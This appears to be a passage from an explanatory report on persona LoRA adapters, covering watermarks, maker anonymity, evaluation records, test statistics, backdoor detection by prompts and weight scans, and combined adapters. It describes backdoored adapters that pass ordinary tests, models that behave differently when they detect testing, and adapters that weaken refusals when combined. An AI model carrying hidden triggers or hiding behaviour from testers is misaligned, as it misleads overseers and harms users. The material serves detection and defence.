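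A maker who expects copying can train a hidden mark, called a watermark, into the adapter before release. *LoRAGuard* (2025) describes one designed to keep working when people combine adapters, and the maker can add it to other adapters for the same base model without retraining them. A watermark could help Wren show that someone had used the tutor without credit. It would not help the victim of a malicious adapter, whose maker has no reason to include one. Thakur and Khoury also cite a 2022 survey of watermarks for neural networks, which found none that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning (deleting less important weights).

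### Should makers have to give their names?

At best, all these tools can trace an adapter only to a file, a key or an account. There are good reasons both for and against making the person behind it identifiable.

Most makers of persona adapters harm nobody, and many have a reason to stay anonymous. Someone who writes erotic role-play may not want an employer to know. Someone who makes a satirical Xi Jinping could face much more serious consequences. Requiring real names would probably drive many of these people away while serious criminals used stolen identities.

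Victims can have little recourse when an adapter's maker is anonymous. A woman whose former partner has trained an adapter on her messages can ask a hub to delete it, but to claim compensation she usually has to show who made it. A detailed provenance record could also hurt her if its description of the data names her, so the people in the data may need anonymity even when the maker does not.

A pseudonymous key is the least intrusive option. Wren signs every adapter with the same key and never gives a name. Users can recognise Wren's work on any hub, and a hub can block everything signed with that key if Wren turns out to be malicious. But Wren can create another key in seconds. The new key would have no reputation, which matters to someone with a following but not to someone who wants to upload one abusive file.

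To verify an account, the hub checks something harder to replace, such as a phone number, payment card or identity document. This makes it more difficult for a banned user to return, but it also excludes people without the right documents and creates a database that hackers or governments may want. Verification has fewer drawbacks for companies, which usually want to be identified. For example, a badge confirming which account belongs to Alibaba protects users against imitators without exposing hobbyists' identities.

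The third option is for the hub or an independent body to hold the maker's identity and disclose it only when a court orders it to. The public would see only a pseudonym, and a victim with a good case could still sue. Obeying orders from every government would put the Xi satirist in danger, but if the holder obeyed only its own country's courts, the system might be useless to a victim abroad. Going to court also takes money and time that many victims don't have.

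A pseudonymous key seems sufficient for an adapter that plays a penguin or an algebra tutor, because the possible harm is too small to justify collecting every uploader's identity. The case for a sealed identity is stronger when an adapter imitates a real private person. A hub could require one for such uploads, although abusive uploaders would have a reason not to label them as imitations of real people, as on Civitai.

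## Can an evaluation record show what an adapter will do?

An evaluation record can only partly show what an adapter will do. It can show how often the adapter gave bad answers on a particular test, under the conditions the tester used, but it can't rule out rare failures or hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase. Programs that scan an adapter's weights for hidden behaviour have done very well in small experiments, but they need to be calibrated separately for different base models.

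### What a useful record contains

Suppose Wren, the hobbyist with the signed algebra tutor, tests whether it still refuses harmful requests. A useful record of the test might look like this, again with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adapter | Algebra Tutor, version 3; weights 7c1e…90ab |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revision 5b0f…c2d7 |
| Strength | 1.0, with no other adapters loaded |
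| Prompt template | Qwen's chat format and the tutor's system prompt |
| Quantisation | 4 bits; name and version of the tool |
| Answer settings | Moderate randomness, one answer per request |
| Test set | 300 harmful requests, version 2; name and version of the test software |
| Grader | A safety classifier, version 1.1; Wren checked 50 of its verdicts |
| Result | 6 harmful answers, compared with 3 from the base model alone |
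| Tester | Wren, 14 November 2026 |

If Wren signs the record together with the adapter, nobody can quietly attach the result to a different file.

The record needs this much detail because changing almost any entry can change the result. For example, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, varied the strength at which they combined ordinary adapters with one that had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. The hidden behaviour appeared in 67% of the tests that contained a trigger when both were at half strength, and in 91% at full strength.

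Scores also depend on the software that runs the test. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has been reported as scoring both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the different programs that ran the test. A reader who saw only the lower score might think that an adapter scoring 55 had improved the model.

Graders also make mistakes. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tested some adapters that made their base model produce only repetitive gibberish. A small safety classifier judged 99% of the answers unsafe, but GPT-4o reviewed 300 of them and found none harmful. A record with only the classifier's score would have made a useless model look extremely dangerous.

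The size of the base model can matter too. Earlier research on larger models found that a backdoor planted in one language could work almost perfectly in others. When Li and colleagues tried this on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, it failed completely.

### What hubs record today

InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals, a system for collecting test results from across its hub. Each model's repository holds its scores in small text files. The hub shows these scores on the model's page and on a leaderboard for each test.

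Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists only three required entries for a result: the test, the task within it and the score. The tester can add the test's version, the date, a link to the full output and notes. There is no field for the model's version, the adapter's strength, or the base model's version or quantisation. A tester could put these in the notes, but software can't reliably compare notes that everyone words differently. The hub keeps a dated history of each repository, which may help a reader guess which version the tester used.

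Some results have a "verified" badge, which means the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a standard program. This makes it hard for a maker to invent a score. The badge doesn't show that the test was relevant. Hugging Face's example tests cover knowledge, reasoning and maths. Someone could register a safety test, but the company has to approve each new test.

Anyone can submit a result for someone else's model, but according to EvalEval, the coalition behind a separate format for test results, the model's author can close the submission or hide the result. An adapter's author could therefore hide a poor safety score on its page and leave a good maths score visible.

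EvalEval's format, Every Eval Ever, is closer to Wren's record. It has fields for the settings, the scoring method and how the model was run, and it distinguishes tests by a model's developer from tests by outsiders. Unknown settings are marked as missing instead of being filled in with defaults. The record can also include every prompt and answer, so a reader could tell a villain's menacing joke from real instructions.

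By May 2026, Batzner and colleagues had collected more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Even if all those models were on Hugging Face, they would be less than 1% of the models hosted there.

Nobody seems to have counted how many adapters come with safety results. The share is probably small, since many models have no card and even a detailed card may not include test results. Where scores exist, they often come from the adapter's maker. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes model cards as an overview from the author's perspective.

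### What 300 good answers prove

Suppose an adapter gives no harmful answers to 300 independent requests. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely may get through a short test by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

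The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of test requests. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests, and 0.01% would take 30,000. A 1% failure rate may not matter much for a hobbyist with one user, but at that rate a role-play website that received 10,000 harmful requests a day would give about 100 harmful answers a day.

Wren's tutor failed 6 times in 300, or 2%. The 95% range for its true rate is roughly 1% to 4%. The base model failed 3 times, so the adapter may have doubled the rate of harmful answers or not changed it at all. Wren would need around 2,300 requests for each model to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 2% from one of 1%. Few hobbyists will run that many, and if a record gives only percentages, readers can't tell that the sample was too small.

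These calculations assume that the requests are independent. If Wren wrote 10 requests and reworded each one 30 times, the test would provide much less evidence than 300 separate requests. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Wren can learn little about requests in Polish from a test in English. And if the adapter misbehaves only after a phrase that appears in none of the requests, the test would miss it even with 300,000 requests.

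### How a backdoor gets past ordinary tests

A backdoor's trigger may be an odd string of words known only to its maker, or something that users will eventually type. Liu and colleagues imagine an adapter that summarises text well but smears a political candidate whenever someone mentions the candidate's name.

On a role-play test, an ordinary adapter for Sheldon Cooper, a character in *The Big Bang Theory*, scored 26.8, and a version with a backdoor scored 26.2. The backdoored version misbehaved in 96% of the tests that contained its trigger, but someone who tried both versions without the trigger would have no reason to suspect either.

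Several other checks did little better in Liu and colleagues' experiments with other kinds of adapter. Text from backdoored models was 3.6% less predictable than usual by a standard measure, too small a difference to identify a bad answer. Part of a trigger set off the hidden behaviour only about 4% of the time, so users were unlikely to discover it by accident. Adding another adapter, trained to make models safer, barely helped. On medical questions, the hidden behaviour still appeared in 91% of triggered tests, down from almost 100%.

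Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they made the backdoored adapters themselves, as did the researchers who built the detectors described below. Their results show that a persona could hide a backdoor, but not how many personas on hubs do.

### Looking for backdoors with test prompts

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can try many phrases and look for sudden changes in behaviour. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how well this works on 34 adapters, 30 of which had a working or partly working backdoor. The adapters were not personas but classifiers that detect messages trying to hijack a chatbot. The trigger made the backdoored ones let such messages through. On ordinary messages, the clean and backdoored adapters were about equally accurate, at around 95%.

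The test caught all 30 backdoored adapters when it included phrases similar to the trigger, even if it didn't include the exact trigger. Without similar phrases, it caught 25 or 26, depending on which of two scoring methods Lelle used. The adapters it missed had backdoors that worked only some of the time. With another kind of trigger, one of the scoring methods failed completely unless the test included similar phrases.

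The test raised no false alarms, but this is weak evidence that its false alarm rate is low. There were only four clean adapters, and Lelle had set the threshold so that none of them would be flagged. Even if four new clean adapters had passed the test, the true false alarm rate could have been as high as 53%, by the same calculation used for Wren's 300 requests.

Personas would probably be harder to test than classifiers. A classifier gives one of two answers, so a program can count the wrong ones, but a pirate persona can answer a question in thousands of acceptable ways, and the tester has to decide in advance what bad behaviour would look like. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) also note in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that some open-weight models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so an adapter's backdoor might stay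 inactive during a test and still work later.

### Scanning the weights

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues check an adapter for a backdoor without running the model, so the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger. Their detector calculates five statistics for each of the adapter's corrections to four matrices in one layer of the model. These describe how large the correction is and how much it depends on a few dominant patterns. A simple classifier then uses the 20 numbers to label the adapter as backdoored or clean.

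Researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three base models to distinguish backdoored adapters from clean ones. The base models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each classifier made no mistakes when tested on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters it had not seen before.

The result is impressive, but the new adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker would not try to fool the detector. Although the detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%.

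As with tests of a model's ancestry, even a much lower false-positive rate would cause trouble on a large hub. Suppose a detector catches every backdoor but wrongly flags 1% of clean adapters, and one adapter in 10,000 has a backdoor. Among 156,000 adapters, it would flag about 16 with backdoors and 1,560 clean ones. A hub could use the detector to choose which adapters to examine more closely, but deleting everything it flagged would be unfair.

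Lelle also tried scanning weights. One statistic measures how much the size of the correction varies across the model's matrices. It separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones, taking less than a second per adapter, but it worked badly on other base models. The table shows its AUC, the chance that it scores a random backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

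| Base model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.56 |

Other statistics worked perfectly on the Llama model, but Lelle had only six adapters for it, and a hub would need to know in advance which statistic to use. The right threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold chosen for rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. That problem is easier to fix, because a hub can keep a separate threshold for each rank. The slower test with prompts transferred better between models. Its threshold for the small Qwen model also worked on the larger one without adjustment.

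The two studies disagree about what a backdoor looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the corrections in backdoored adapters were unusually concentrated in a few patterns. Lelle found that measures of this concentration detected backdoors little better than guessing, and that the corrections were instead slightly larger across many matrices. Both may be right about their own adapters, since they used different tasks and base models. But a hub probably can't rely on a single sign to detect backdoors in every upload.

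Another option is to repair a suspicious adapter. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the adapter's corrections to suppress triggered behaviour without changing the base model. It took less than 20 seconds per adapter and worked against five kinds of backdoor on three models, with little loss of ordinary performance. But a repaired adapter is a new file, so earlier test results no longer apply to it.

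### Do the weights predict harmful answers?

A persona adapter can remove a model's refusals without containing a backdoor, and hub operators would like to detect this from the weights too. Paul tested whether this is possible on 38 adapters for one base model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Ten were ordinary adapters trained on good answers. Others were trained to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers using direct preference optimisation, the method Maiya and colleagues used for their personas.

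Paul trained a classifier to tell ordinary adapters from altered ones by their weights, then gave the models Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful requests. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score and the rate of harmful answers had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The classifier mostly separated altered adapters from ordinary ones, but its scores were a poor guide to how harmful an altered adapter was. Nearly all the ordinary adapters scored close to 0 and nearly all the altered ones close to 1. The adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 27% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 11% for the ordinary ones. Those trained to be unhelpful complied with only 15%, but scored just as high.

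Paul also trained the two groups differently, using copying of good answers for all the ordinary adapters and preference optimisation for all the altered ones in this comparison. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the training method as well as the harm. If so, it might flag Maiya and colleagues' loving persona simply because of how they trained it. Harmless adapters trained by preference optimisation would have settled the question, but Paul did not include any.

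The classifier failed completely on adapters that Paul built by a third method, directly from a model's internal activity. It rated every one of them safer than every adapter trained by preference optimisation. These were the adapters that produced gibberish, so it is unclear whether the classifier would also fail on working adapters built this way.

Paul acknowledges most of these limits. For now, a scan like this is better suited to a company that trains all its adapters the same way than to a public hub, which receives adapters made by many methods for many base models.

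### Why combinations are hard to test

Adapters that pass a test separately can fail it when combined. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that people can cause this deliberately by building adapters that seem harmless alone but weaken a model's refusals when used together.

Ordinary adapters can also interfere with one another. *Audit Before You Merge* combined four adapters that had each passed its basic checks. A simple merge lowered the model's score by 10.5 percentage points on school maths problems and 18.3 points on programming. A method that added the adapters at half strength kept the scores about the same as the original model's. These tests measured ability, not safety, but they show why a record should state the strength of every adapter in the combination.

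A hub can't test every combination in advance. With 100 adapters for the same base model, the numbers of possible pairs and triples are:

Pairs: (100 × 99) / 2 = 4,950

Triples: (100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2) = 161,700

At 300 requests per combination and one second per answer, testing the pairs would take 17 days on one machine, and testing the triples would take about 18 months. This assumes that everyone uses the adapters at full strength. If each adapter could have one of three strengths, the pairs alone would have 44,550 versions. A set of 1,000 adapters would have 499,500 pairs even at a single strength.

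A hub could still test the most common combinations and warn users that a result applies only to an adapter on its own. The person who chooses any other combination has to test it, since nobody else knows what it is.

### Who should run the tests?

The main options differ in cost and in how far a reader can trust the result:

| Tester | Cost | Independence | Reason to cheat or look away | Claim the result can support |
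|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Low, but a volunteer pays it | None | Wants downloads, praise or sales | The maker reports this score under these conditions |
| Hub, on upload | Low per adapter, high in total | Fairly good | Wants plenty of uploads and few disputes | This file got this score on the standard test |
| Third party | High per adapter | Good, unless the maker pays | May want repeat business or a striking result | An outsider tried to make it fail and found these problems |
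| Deployer | Moderate, and repeated after each change | None | Wants to launch the product | The whole system behaved this way in its intended use |

Makers know their characters best and can test them before anyone else downloads them, but they can also train an adapter on the test questions, or run the test repeatedly and publish only the best result. If an adapter gives harmful answers 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of answering 300 requests without a failure. If the maker runs ten such tests with fresh requests, the chance that at least one shows no failures rises to about 40%. Publishing all the answers from that test makes it harder to invent a score, but doesn't reveal the other nine.

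A hub could run the same test on every upload, with the adapter on and off, and record exactly which files it tested. Sending 300 requests to each of 156,000 adapters would produce about 47 million answers. At one second per answer, the job would take 18 months on one graphics card or less than a week on a hundred. Large base models would need more hardware, but a big hub could plausibly afford it. The hub would have to keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly so that makers couldn't train their adapters to pass. The test would catch many adapters that had lost their refusals by accident, such as the Freddy Krueger persona, but it would be much less likely to catch a backdoor.

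Third parties can test an adapter for longer and look for failures that a standard test would miss, for example by talking to a companion for weeks as a lonely user might. That is too much work for most uploads, so it makes sense mainly for adapters that are very popular or imitate real people. The results also need to be published where the adapter's maker can't hide them. Every Eval Ever is better for this than the adapter's own page, because nobody can alter a record once the project has accepted it. Its maintainers can only add a correction or retract the record openly.

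Only the deployer, such as a company that runs a role-play website, knows the final system prompt, the quantisation, the other adapters and the people who will use the character. It can also keep checking real conversations after launch, which may reveal a trigger that no test included. A good score from the maker or the hub can't replace the deployer's own checks, because the deployer may have changed many of the entries in the record since that test.

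A person who runs an adapter at home is in the same position as the deployer, but has no staff. They can ask a new character a few questions, such as whether it is an AI or whether an obviously false belief is true. They learn something useful if it answers wrongly, but even if it gets ten out of ten right, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 26%.
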